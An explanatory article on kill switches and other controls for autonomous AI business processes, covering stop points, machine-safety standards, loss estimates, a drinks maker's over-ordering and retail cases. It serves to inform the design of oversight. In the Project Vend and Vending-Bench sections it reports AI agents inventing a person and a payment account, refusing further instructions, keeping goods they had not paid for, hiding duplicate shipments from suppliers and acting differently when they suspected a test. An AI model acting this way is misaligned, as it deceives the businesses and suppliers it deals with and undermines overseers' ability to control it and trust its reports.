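# Kill switches for autonomous AI business processes: how they are built, where they fail, and the case of a stock system that over-ordered from bad data

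## What a kill switch stops and how long a stop takes

In an automated business process, software carries out a series of actions, such as placing orders, paying invoices, trading securities or changing customer records, without a person approving each one. Much of that software follows fixed rules. Some of it now consists of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose actions and carry them out through software tools, with little or no approval of individual steps. A kill switch is a control that lets an authorised person halt an automated process, or a chosen part of it, when it goes wrong.

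Autonomous processes can go wrong with or without an attacker. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with five other cyber security agencies, describes a scenario in which a company lets an agent handle procurement approvals and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over one minor tool in the workflow and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent performing the actions. In a case with no attacker, a drinks maker's AI system misread new labels and kept ordering production.

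People use the term "kill switch" loosely. The trade publication TechTarget applies it to manual buttons, automatic triggers, temporary quarantines and whole management platforms. *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, from the accountants' body ICAEW, uses it more narrowly for a last-resort control that immediately removes the agent's access to a company's systems. In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) separately tested a hard stop, a spend ceiling, a human-approved pause and a breaker for repetitive loops. Treating these controls separately is better because they fail in different ways.

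Suppose a company has an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices and sends payment instructions to the company's bank. After a software change, the agent starts treating old invoices as new and pays ten of them again every minute, at $200 each.

A finance manager who spots the duplicates and presses "stop" is using a kill switch. A circuit breaker halts the system automatically, for example when the number of payments in the last ten minutes passes three times the usual figure, but it responds only to the quantity that somebody thought to measure. With a hard limit, software outside the agent checks each payment before it leaves and blocks any that would take the hour's total above, say, $5,000. The agent may keep running and attempting payments. A pause holds the whole queue so that staff can pick out the good payments and release them.

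None of these brings money back. That requires a separate reversal, such as a recall request to the bank or a refund from the supplier, and either may fail. According to a Gulf News opinion article built around a similar payment agent, staff must first find out whether each payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. Meanwhile, the company needs a fallback for paying other bills as they fall due, which may just be two clerks using the bank's website.

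### Where a stop can act

A payment passes through several systems between the agent's decision and the supplier's account. Staff can interrupt it at six points, but a stop at any of them leaves some activity running.

The weakest kind of kill switch is an instruction to the agent. Somebody types "stop", or the agent's standing instructions include a rule to halt above a certain sum. The program, its permissions and its connections don't change, so the stop works only if the model obeys. In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised against relying on such instructions. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency warned that an agent may lose important constraints during a long task, when software compresses the text the model is working from, and told organisations to combine prompts with technical controls. TechTarget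 makes the stronger claim that an agent able to ignore a stop command will ignore it. That claim is too strong, because the article supports it with an argument about goal-seeking rather than a test. The design rule drawn from it, to put the switch outside the model's reasoning, is still sound because such a switch works whether or not the model would have obeyed.

Most people probably picture a kill switch as ending the running program. An operator terminates the process, or the container (the sealed environment in which a server runs it), and that copy of the agent makes no more choices, though other copies might. Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation. A scheduler may also start a new copy on the hour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before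 disaster strikes* (2026) describes the same difficulty at a larger scale, with strong AI systems running across multiple computers and no single plug to pull. Ending the program also leaves the agent's keys valid for any script that holds them.

Those keys, along with tokens and passwords, are credentials, which a system uses to prove that it may use another system. A major advantage of revoking a credential is that it affects every copy of the agent using it, including copies nobody knew about. The program keeps running, but other systems refuse its requests. The refusals may not start at once. If a receiving system checks permission only at start-up, it can go on accepting requests because of an old "allow" decision, a flaw that appears in another of the six agencies' scenarios. Sessions that are already open pose a similar problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls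 for Agentic AI Systems* says the NCSC counts authenticated sessions towards the damage an agent could do, and lists short-lived credentials as part of the remedy. If the bank's system accepts a token until it expires, and tokens last an hour, revocation may take up to an hour to work.

Revoking an agent's login can also stop other processes that use it. An agent that pays a vendor twice does so with a real employee or system login, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026). If the payroll run shares that login, revoking it halts payroll too. This is why the NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity.

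A gateway, or proxy, is a server that the agent's tool calls must pass through. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends using one to check calls for sudden spikes in their rate or unusually large data pulls. A gateway also suits selective stops, because an operator can block payments and still let the agent read invoices. If the gateway adds the credentials to each request, as the NCSC suggests, the agent never holds a key that it could use elsewhere. Closing the gateway does not stop the agent itself or any calls the gateway has already forwarded. It also does not block calls to tools connected directly to the agent.

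Cutting network access is a blunter way to stop an agent. Turner reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to restrict network access quickly and to break the link between an agent and the infrastructure running its model, because stopping the agent's process may not be enough. Without the model, the agent cannot choose a next step, but a script it has already started can run to the end. Work inside the isolated zone continues too, so an agent on the same machine as the customer database can still change records there. The cut may also hamper recovery if the company's recall requests to the bank use the same connection.

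A network failure can also block the stop command. TechTarget suggests designing the agent to switch to a locked or limited mode whenever it loses contact with the control system.

The last place to stop the process is the receiving system, which in the example is the bank. The company asks the bank to block outgoing payments from the account. This is the only stop that can catch in-flight work, meaning orders, payments or jobs already handed to another system or firm when somebody triggers the stop. The agent keeps sending instructions, however, so staff must sort a backlog of good and bad ones before they reopen the account. The stop also depends on another firm answering the telephone. Companies that skip it run the risk Gulf News describes, that their own dashboard shows no activity while connected services work through earlier instructions.

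### The emergency stop in machine safety

AI kill switches are modelled on the red emergency stop button on factory machines, which has much more exact rules. TechTarget notes that AI kill switches have no overarching design standard, whereas machine emergency stops have had an international one since the 1990s. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of ISO 13850, adopted an earlier European standard, EN 418:1992. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. It also requires the actuator to be red, on a yellow background as far as practicable.

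The current rules for machines are stricter than those most software stop buttons follow. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition, requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override every other function of the machine, without impairing other protective functions such as the release of trapped people. A payment stop that also blocked recalls would break this rule. The stop must hold until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine. For the payment agent, this would mean that lifting the stop does not release the backlog. Someone would have to check the queue and then start the agent as a separate step.

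Another standard, IEC 60204-1 (EN 60204-1 in Europe), covers how a machine comes to rest. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three categories. In category 0, the control system immediately cuts power to the actuators (the motors and cylinders that drive the machine). Category 1 is a controlled stop in which the power stays on until the machine has come to rest and then goes off. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards. ISO's first edition permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and wenglor's *Stop Category* also rules out category 2 when there is danger.

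The categories carry over to software fairly well. Terminating the payment agent mid-instruction resembles category 0. It is quick, but it may leave a payment that the bank has received and the company's ledger has not recorded, and somebody could later pay it again. Letting the agent finish its current payment and then revoking its credentials resembles category 1. A pause that leaves the credentials valid resembles category 2, and under the machine builders' rule it would not qualify as an emergency stop.

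The European Union's machinery law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, also requires emergency stop devices to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them" (Annex III, section 1.2.4.3). Both ISO editions have the same rule. On a metal press, a guard keeps the operator's hand out from under the tool, while the stop button helps only once something dangerous is already happening, and only if someone can reach it. In the payment example, the hard limit serves as the guard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors ask for similar layers around agents: live monitoring and interruption while a task runs, mandatory human approval for decision-making steps, and auditing and reversibility afterwards.

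Several smaller provisions of the EU law fit business software closely. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. A company would break the equivalent rule for software if it stopped its ordering agent but forgot to stop the system that turns orders into factory schedules. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must stop automatically if it detects no validation signal within a specified time, which makes the lost-connection rule a legal duty for these machines.

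The law also exempts machines in which an emergency stop device would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. An emergency stop would not help with some agent failures either. If an agent deletes a database in one call, the damage is done before anyone notices, and only a limit set beforehand or a backup kept elsewhere helps.

### Stopping time and the loss it allows

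ISO's first edition contains a small timeline of an emergency stop. Its first marked event is a person becoming aware that a stop is necessary. Beside a press that is a fair place to begin, since the operator can see and hear the trouble. A duplicate payment makes no noise. For a business process the clock has to start earlier, and stopping time here means the whole period from the first wrong action to the last. It has three parts, and they give a simple estimate of the damage:

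loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect) + in-flight work

Each payment counts once. It belongs to the first part of the sum if the money has gone out, and to in-flight work if the bank has accepted the instruction but not yet executed it, and will do so unless someone intervenes. The total is the loss before any reversal, and any money the company later recovers reduces it.

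In the example, the process sends ten wrong payments a minute at $200 each, or $2,000 a minute. If staff take 20 minutes to notice and 5 to decide, and the stop takes 2 to work, the process sends 270 wrong payments in 27 minutes, worth $54,000. Another 30 payments in the bank's queue would add $6,000 if nobody recalled them.

Changing one figure at a time shows where the money goes.

| Change to the example | Stopping time | Loss, without in-flight work |
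|---|---|---|
| None | 27 minutes | $54,000 |
| The stop takes effect at once | 25 minutes | $50,000 |
| Staff decide at once | 22 minutes | $44,000 |
| Staff notice after 5 minutes instead of 20 | 12 minutes | $24,000 |

In this invented example, a perfect switch saves $4,000 out of $54,000. TechTarget says a kill switch should work in fractions of a second, but here that would reduce only the shortest of the three delays. A trading system that loses millions a minute would look different, but the pattern is worth remembering when a product is sold on how fast it stops a process.

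There is no fixed limit on how long a fault can go unnoticed. The six agencies warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the same concern. Noticing takes longer at night and on weekends. If the duplicates begin when the office closes and nobody looks for ten hours, the loss reaches $1.2 million, assuming the account holds that much. According to Turner, the NCSC suggests that organisations first run their experiments with agents during office hours, which is a simple way to shorten the time to notice.

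The decision to stop a process should take seconds, as it does on a factory floor. ISO requires stop buttons to be designed so that people can press them without thinking about the consequences. Few business processes meet that condition. A manager who halts payments may leave suppliers unpaid over a false alarm, and may not be sure they have the authority to do it. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the company's chief information officer gets to press the button when AI is built into business software. Technical teams may know how to disconnect a system while business and risk teams know what the interruption could affect, so Gulf News recommends agreeing before any incident on who can stop activity and who can approve a restart.

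Some of the hesitation is rational, because stopping for a false alarm also costs money. Suppose a needless stop costs $1,000 in late fees and staff time. At the rate above, five minutes of hesitation over a real fault costs $10,000. Stopping at once is then cheaper on average if more than one alarm in eleven is real. If a needless stop cost $10,000, more than half the alarms would have to be real. A company can therefore shorten its decisions by making stops cheaper, for example with a gateway that blocks only payments or a fallback that staff have practised.

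The formula uses a constant rate of harm, which suits an agent that repeats the same mistake at a steady pace. It will understate the loss if the agent creates sub-agents that repeat the error, or if other systems act on the agent's wrong records. In those cases one has to add up the harm minute by minute, with the later minutes adding the most.

A hard spending limit caps the loss in each counting hour, however long people take to respond. With a limit of $5,000 an hour, enforced outside the agent, the duplicates use up the allowance after 25 payments, or two and a half minutes. The 27-minute fault then costs $5,000 instead of $54,000, or $10,000 if the allowance renews on the clock hour and the fault straddles it. The limit also covers in-flight work, because the software counts each instruction before sending it.

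An agent with an hourly spending cap can still lose more than the cap in total. Over the ten unattended hours it loses about $50,000, because the $5,000 allowance renews every hour. Under the machine builders' reset rule, the first breach halts all payments until a person reopens them, so the loss stays at $5,000 however long that takes. Strictly, this is a circuit breaker attached to a hard limit, and it also delays every legitimate payment until the reset.

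The cap must also be higher than the company's normal spending. A company that legitimately pays out $40,000 an hour cannot use a $5,000 limit and needs narrower rules, such as a cap for each supplier or a ban on paying the same invoice number twice. The ban would have blocked every duplicate payment in the example, but it would not have stopped a payment of the right invoice to the wrong bank account.

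## The drinks maker whose system kept ordering more cans

In March 2026 CNBC published an article by Barbara Booth about AI systems that go wrong without anybody noticing. It described a drinks manufacturer that had introduced holiday labels on its cans. The company's AI system did not recognise the labels, treated the cans as an error, and ordered production the company did not need.

Second-hand accounts of the article agree on that outline and on little else. The company is unnamed. Some accounts put the excess at "thousands" of cans and others at "hundreds of thousands", while Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* gives no quantity. Readers can therefore rely on the cause and direction of the error, but not on its size. Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates the article to 1 March.

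The company produced the excess drinks itself rather than buying them from a supplier. That should have made the excess easier to stop, because a manufacturer can cancel its own production runs without asking another firm. Once a can is filled and sealed, though, the company can only sell it or scrap it, and a can with a holiday label is harder to sell after the holiday.

CNBC called this sort of fault "silent failure at scale". Virtuwise describes it as minor errors that compound over weeks or months before anyone detects them. The software keeps running and its output looks normal, since an order for surplus cans has the same format as an order for cans that customers want. Another example in the article was a customer-service AI that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews.

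An expert in the article blamed systems that are "doing exactly what you told them to do, not just what you meant". That describes the refunds well, since somebody had presumably made good reviews the goal, but it fits the cans less well. The company did want enough cans in stock, and the system more likely had the wrong count of how many there were. A reordering program without AI would have made the same mistake given the same count.

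### How an uncounted delivery becomes another order

A stock system that looked only at the shelf would order the same goods again every day until the first delivery arrived. The usual rule therefore adds whatever is already on its way:

inventory position = recorded stock + open orders

An open order is one that the system has placed and the factory or supplier has not yet delivered. At each review, the system orders enough to bring the position back up to a target:

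order = target − inventory position

When the counts are right and sales are steady, each order equals what customers have bought since the last one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a drinks company sells 20,000 cans a day. Its target is 300,000 cans, and cans arrive three days after the system orders them. After an ordinary day's order, the warehouse holds 240,000 cans and 60,000 are on their way. Every can ordered from day 0 onwards carries a new label.

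The cans ordered on day 0 reach the warehouse on day 3. The factory reports the order as complete, so these 20,000 cans leave the list of open orders. The warehouse scanner does not recognise the label, so they are never added to the recorded stock. The system then orders 40,000 cans, 20,000 to replace those that customers bought and 20,000 to replace those that went uncounted. The new cans carry the same label, so they also go uncounted when they arrive on day 6, and the system orders 20,000 to cover sales and another 40,000 to replace them. From day 3, each day's order is 20,000 plus the number of cans that went uncounted that day.

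In the table, "excess" means cans ordered beyond the 20,000 a day the company needed. The last two columns show where the excess cans are at the end of each period.

| Days | Ordered each day | Total excess ordered | Excess in the warehouse | Excess still to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| 6–8 | 60,000 | 180,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
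| 9–11 | 80,000 | 360,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 12–14 | 100,000 | 600,000 | 360,000 | 240,000 |

The surplus grows faster the longer the fault continues. Six days of inflated orders, to the end of day 8, produce 180,000 surplus cans, and twelve days produce 600,000. Multiplying the first day's surplus by the number of days it takes to stop the system would therefore greatly underestimate the total. Faster delivery increases the surplus, because the system reorders each uncounted delivery sooner. With next-day delivery, the same fault would leave the company with 1.32 million surplus cans on order or in the warehouse by day 11, instead of 360,000. A real factory would probably run out of capacity before then, which would act as an accidental hard limit.

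Whether the system treats the new cans as missing or defective, it orders replacements, which carry the same label that caused the trouble. It over-orders because two records disagree. If the order had stayed open until the scanner recognised the cans, the inventory position would have been correct, and the system would have kept ordering 20,000 a day while staff saw a growing list of overdue deliveries. An unreadable label is therefore not enough by itself to cause over-ordering, and Virtuwise does not explain which records went wrong at the drinks maker.

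By day 11 of the example, if the warehouse ships its oldest cans first, the record shows 60,000 cans but the building holds 420,000. Anyone who walked in would see the problem, but a dashboard would show low stock and large orders on the way, which is about normal shortly before a holiday.

### What a stop, a cap and a count would each save

A manager who presses the kill switch on day 11, just after that day's order, prevents the next three days' orders, which would have added 240,000 surplus cans. But 240,000 cans are already on order, against the usual 60,000, so 180,000 surplus cans will still arrive unless somebody also cancels open orders. How many the company can cancel depends on how far the work has gone. It can drop tomorrow's production run, but not a run the line has already finished.

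Stopping the system also doesn't correct the wrong count. If a clerk takes over ordering and works from the recorded 60,000 cans, the clerk may well over-order too. Someone has to count the cans in the warehouse before the company orders by hand or switches the system back on.

With a hard limit of 40,000 cans a day, orders reach the limit on day 3 and stay there. The surplus then grows by 20,000 cans a day, reaching 240,000 on day 14 instead of the 600,000 it would reach without a limit. That is still twelve days' sales. A limit of 25,000 would hold the surplus to 60,000, but the company would then have little room to build up stock for a busy season.

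A circuit breaker has a similar problem with seasons. If it halts ordering whenever a day's order exceeds twice the usual figure, it trips on day 6, when the company has ordered 60,000 surplus cans. That is a good result if staff heed the halt, but companies launch holiday labels when they expect to sell more, so staff could easily think the halt is unnecessary and override it.

The best control in the example is a separate program that compares, every day, the number of cans the factory reports as delivered with the number the warehouse adds to its records. On day 3 the factory reports 20,000 cans and the warehouse adds none. If the mismatch halts ordering that morning, the first inflated order never goes out and there is no surplus to cancel or sell off. The comparison detects the fault directly, whereas the breaker trips only after the fault has inflated the orders. The comparison needs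 some tolerance for breakages and late scans, but a whole missing delivery would exceed any sensible allowance. Scanning one sample can before the launch would have taken even less effort.

Virtuwise's remedies in the CNBC article include kill switches, clear operational boundaries, and a move from approving individual steps to supervising patterns of performance. Comparing deliveries with counts is an example of that supervision, and in this case it saves far more than the switch does.

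### Claude as a shopkeeper

In the can example, the ordering arithmetic is correct and only the count is wrong, a problem that retailers such as Target Canada have also had. An AI agent built on a language model can add its own errors, because it decides each time what to buy and how much.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a trial of this with real goods, in which the AI company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius by staff, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack. To restock, it emailed Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, whose employees filled the shelves. Andon Labs also acted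 as the wholesaler, though nobody made this clear to the agent.

The limit on order size was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model works from. According to the part Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, the storage space held about 30 of each product, and the agent was not to place orders much larger than that. The agent, Claudius, seems to have managed quantities fairly well. Anthropic reports that Claudius monitored its stock and ordered more when supplies ran low.

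The shop lost money mainly through bad pricing. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

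A cap on quantities would have caught only the cube order, and only if that order was unusually large. A rule in the checkout software blocking sales below cost would have stopped the cubes from being sold at a loss.

Correcting the agent did not work for long. An employee questioned a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. A company that pauses an agent, explains its mistake and restarts it may see the same mistake again unless it also changes the software around the agent.

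On 31 March 2025, Claudius also described a conversation about restocking plans with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for other restocking services. By the next morning it was telling customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later went back to normal, but Anthropic could not say exactly what had set off the episode or how the agent had recovered.

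Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on the second phase (December 2025) describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5) and a better-equipped shop. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. When a customer requested a new product, it was instructed to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It still had no access to a payment interface, so that it would always check with a human before buying anything. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

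Anthropic changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Anthropic says the required procedures were among the changes that made the most difference. The human check is the strictest control, and it's practical for a few vending machines. A factory could have a person review its daily production order just as easily. But in the can example, a person who saw only the recorded stock would have approved the order for 40,000.

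An AI supervisor helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and, as Anthropic acknowledges, shared many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead. Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A second approval adds little if the approver is likely to make the same mistake. The comparison in the can example avoids this problem because the factory and the warehouse count the cans separately.

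### Vending-Bench

Before the office shop, Andon Labs built a simulated one. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent looked for wholesalers online, ordered by email and waited a few days for delivery. A second agent stood in for the person who fills the machine. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The agent's score was its net worth, counting unsold goods at wholesale price.

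Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models of early 2025, averaging $2,217.93 over five runs. A person who attempted the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.05. Sonnet's results varied widely. Its worst run ended at $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

The failures usually began with a mistake about a delivery. The agent received an expected arrival date by email and assumed the goods were there from that morning, although they might arrive later in the day. The second agent then reported an error because there was nothing to load. A person could have solved this by checking again later, but the agents tended to try to solve a problem that did not exist, and they rarely recovered.

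Claude 3.5 Haiku made a mistake closer to the one in the can example. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It then emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, but it did not reorder the goods.

Even Sonnet's most successful run had an ordering fault. When the machine ran low, the agent ordered new products instead of first using the stock it had in storage, so the surplus grew. The score did not fall, because it counted unsold goods at their purchase cost. A manufacturer that valued its surplus cans the same way would see no loss in its accounts until it wrote them off.

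Sonnet's shortest run shows that announcing a shutdown does not by itself stop payments. After about two simulated weeks of trouble stocking the machine, the agent wrongly concluded from ten days without sales that the business had failed, and it sent emails announcing the closure. The emails did not affect the system that charged its $2 daily fee, so the charges continued. The agent treated them as theft, tried to report them to the FBI and refused further instructions to carry on. By its own tally it had lost $24. The sum is trivial, but a company that halts an agent can likewise keep being charged for subscriptions or standing orders that the agent set up earlier.

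Those models are now well out of date, and Andon Labs has replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*. It lasts a simulated year and scores only the final bank balance, so surplus stock no longer earns credit. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it also adds adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average final balance of $15,514.70 from the same $500 start, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,181.87.

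Higher earnings did not come with more honest handling of stock. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers. Comparing orders with deliveries should reveal such duplicates, but if an agent gains from the discrepancy and also keeps the stock records, the comparison has to use records that the agent cannot edit.

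Another weakness of simulations is that a model may recognise them. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details of the original Vending-Bench paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th. Its caution in a suspected test is poor evidence of how much it would order for a real company.

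Andon Labs has also run trials with real customers. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven physical vending machines in company offices, where agents decided what to stock and when, and Andon Labs staff helped with orders if an agent asked. In the company's *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Early results were poor, and one business selling funeral programmes had made two sales and lost $503.

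### AI agents against a simple reordering rule

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between AI agents and the rule in the can example. Each agent managed 20 simulated vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The researchers based demand on sales records from a real vending company. Deliveries took three days. The agent paid rent on every unit in the warehouse, so surplus stock cost money even before it expired.

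As a yardstick, the researchers also tested a program with no language model in it. It estimated demand from the previous 30 days and ordered up to a target after counting available stock and outstanding orders. It finished with about 211,000 yuan in cash and stock. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it with an average of about 309,000, and the other four models fell short:

| Manager | Average final assets (yuan) |
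|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Rule-based program | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

The reordering rule doesn't explain the whole gap, because the program also adjusted prices and chose products by their past sales. Surplus stock also wasn't the main problem for every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted very little, but a quarter of its machines stood empty on an average day. Shi and colleagues ran each model only three times, all in one simulated world, so the ranking of the weaker models could well change in another test.

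One run by Kimi K3 resembles the drinks maker's case, except that the stock count was right. Between days 136 and 169, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some of them had not sold during that period. The warehouse held 2,158 units of one such product when the agent ordered 80 more. A hard limit could have blocked this by checking each line of the order against recent sales and the inventory position, since any reasonable stock target would have required no more units of that product.

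GLM-5.3-Flash repeated requests that the simulator had already rejected. On day 163 it made four requests to move four units of a product from the warehouse to a machine, when only three units were left. The simulator rejected all four, and the agent then sent the three remaining units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them in the same way. The mistake did little harm either time, because the simulator checked the stock before moving anything.

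## Stock automation switched off at Target Canada, Zillow and Starbucks

People at Target Canada switched off automatic restocking twice, with opposite effects. Target, an American discount retailer, opened its first three Canadian stores in March 2013. Target Canada's president soon turned the software off because its data was wrong, and store staff checked the shelves instead. Later, some junior analysts turned it off for individual products, reportedly to improve their performance figures, and management did not find out until 2014.

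Most of what is known about the Target Canada case comes from Joe Castaldo's investigation for Canadian Business, published a year after the company collapsed. He interviewed close to 30 former employees, who asked for anonymity. Target declined to comment on specific points.

### Wrong product data at Target Canada

Target Canada used SAP, business software that was new to the company, to store product data and pass it to the programs that forecast demand, restocked stores and ran the warehouses. Staff had to enter details of about 75,000 products before the launch. Young assistants did much of the work. They were under pressure to finish and often lacked the experience to challenge what suppliers told them. They entered some dimensions in inches instead of centimetres and others in the wrong order. Some prices were in the wrong currency. SAP, as the company had set it up, did not warn anyone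 about such errors.

An internal team estimated that the data was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in Target's American business. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to whole products or single entries. The difference matters because a product could have 50 to 80 entries. If each of 50 entries has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, only about 36% of products would have no errors.

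In autumn 2012 the president, Tony Fisher, agreed to halt the merchandising department's normal work so that staff could check every entry with suppliers. A buyer with 1,500 products had at least 75,000 entries to confirm. The check took two weeks, one more than planned, and removed the worst errors, but many others remained.

Some of the remaining errors made deliveries unusable. Suppose an employee ordered 1,000 toothbrushes and recorded that they would come in ten boxes of 100, but the supplier sent four boxes of 250. The warehouse software would have no matching shipment, so workers would put the toothbrushes aside because they could not process them. As in the drinks maker's reordering example, the goods would be in the building but missing from the relevant records.

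Target Canada also ordered far more than it could sell. By autumn 2013 its three distribution centres were overflowing, while customers complained of empty shelves. People caused most of the over-ordering. The forecasting software needed years of sales history, which a new chain did not have, so buyers used projections from American headquarters, which treated the new stores like established ones. Some buyers also trusted suppliers, who expected Target to sell twice as much as Zellers, the chain whose sites it had taken over. Switching off automatic restocking could not correct those forecasts.

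### An off switch without a log or an owner

The restocking software used the dimensions of each product and shelf to calculate whether staff needed to bring out more stock. So many dimensions were wrong that its calculations were unreliable, which staff discovered when the first three stores opened. Fisher turned it off, and employees walked the aisles and checked each shelf. They were slow and made mistakes, but they could spot gaps without relying on the database. The software stayed off until later that year.

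This was a sound use of a kill switch because the person who decided had clear authority, everyone affected knew the software was off, and staff had another way to do the work. Turning it off did not improve the product data, though, and the company went on to open another 21 stores that month.

Stopping the store openings would have been a much harder decision. About a dozen senior employees met Fisher in February 2013, and two voiced strong doubts about the timetable, but neither proposed a delay. Target had paid $1.8 billion for the Zellers leases and would owe rent on stores it did not open. The company noticed the problems quickly but never decided to stop the expansion. Former employees told Castaldo that nobody wanted to be the person who stopped it, even after several rounds of openings had gone badly.

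When a store ran out of a product, a feature in the restocking software notified the distribution centres to send more. Managers judged the analysts in charge of the feature by the percentage of their products in stock, and a vice-president telephoned them when the figure was low. Analysts turned the feature off for some products, which stopped the software from reporting those products as out of stock.

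Suppose an analyst looks after 100 products and 30 are missing from the shelves, so the report shows 70% in stock. The analyst turns off restocking for 25 of the missing products. The report now shows 95% because it no longer counts those 25 as out of stock. Customers still find 30 gaps, and the distribution centres no longer receive requests to fill 25 of them.

Two people involved in the discovery acknowledged that some analysts may simply have made mistakes with unfamiliar software. Castaldo does not say how many analysts or products were affected or how long the practice lasted, so readers cannot work out from his account how many sales were lost.

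Head office had warnings, because store employees phoned to ask why they did not have products that its software showed as in stock. But it had no log of which products people had switched off, so a manager could not easily tell whether a shelf was full or had a gap that nobody had reported. The analysts, rather than someone independent, controlled the switch, and their performance figures improved when they used it.

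Mark Schindele, who took over from Fisher in 2014, ordered the feature fully activated. The company then saw the true in-stock percentages for the first time, and they were very low. A team built a tool that showed whether restocking was on or off for each product and, if it was off, whether there was a good reason, such as the product being seasonal. For some products, the company also took the controls away from the analysts.

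A log of this kind should record who turned the process off, when and why. An expiry date would also help, because a seasonal product switched off in January may otherwise still be off the following December. The company could also have changed the performance measure so that a switched-off product counted as missing unless somebody outside the analyst's team approved the reason. In the example above, the figure would return to 70%, and the analyst would gain nothing by using the switch. I would make this change first because it removes the motive as well as the opportunity.

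Target Canada also added a hard limit in 2014. If an employee entered a product code one digit short, SAP blocked the purchase order until somebody corrected the code. Target's American systems already had such checks, but the Canadian company had not had time to install them before its launch.

Stores were much better stocked by the 2014 holiday season, but the company filed for creditor protection in January 2015. It had spent $7 billion on the expansion and expected no profit until at least 2021. Faulty checkouts, poor locations and the rushed timetable also contributed to the collapse, so it would be wrong to blame it on the off switch.

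### What software and people decided at Zillow Offers

Zillow, the American property website, had an off switch that its managers used openly, but the switch acted on purchases that took months to complete. Through Zillow Offers, the company bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and put them back on the market. It bought about 27,000 homes and sold nearly 17,000 from April 2018 to September 2021, according to CNN Business' *Zillow's home buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*.

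The service depended on predicting what a home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow (2021) told investors that it had aimed to keep its average result within 2% of breaking even, which is $8,000 on a $400,000 home, about the average price in late 2021. In the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76%, or about $23,000 on a home at that price. By November it expected to lose 5% to 7% on homes sold in the fourth quarter, or $20,000 to $28,000 on a home at that price.

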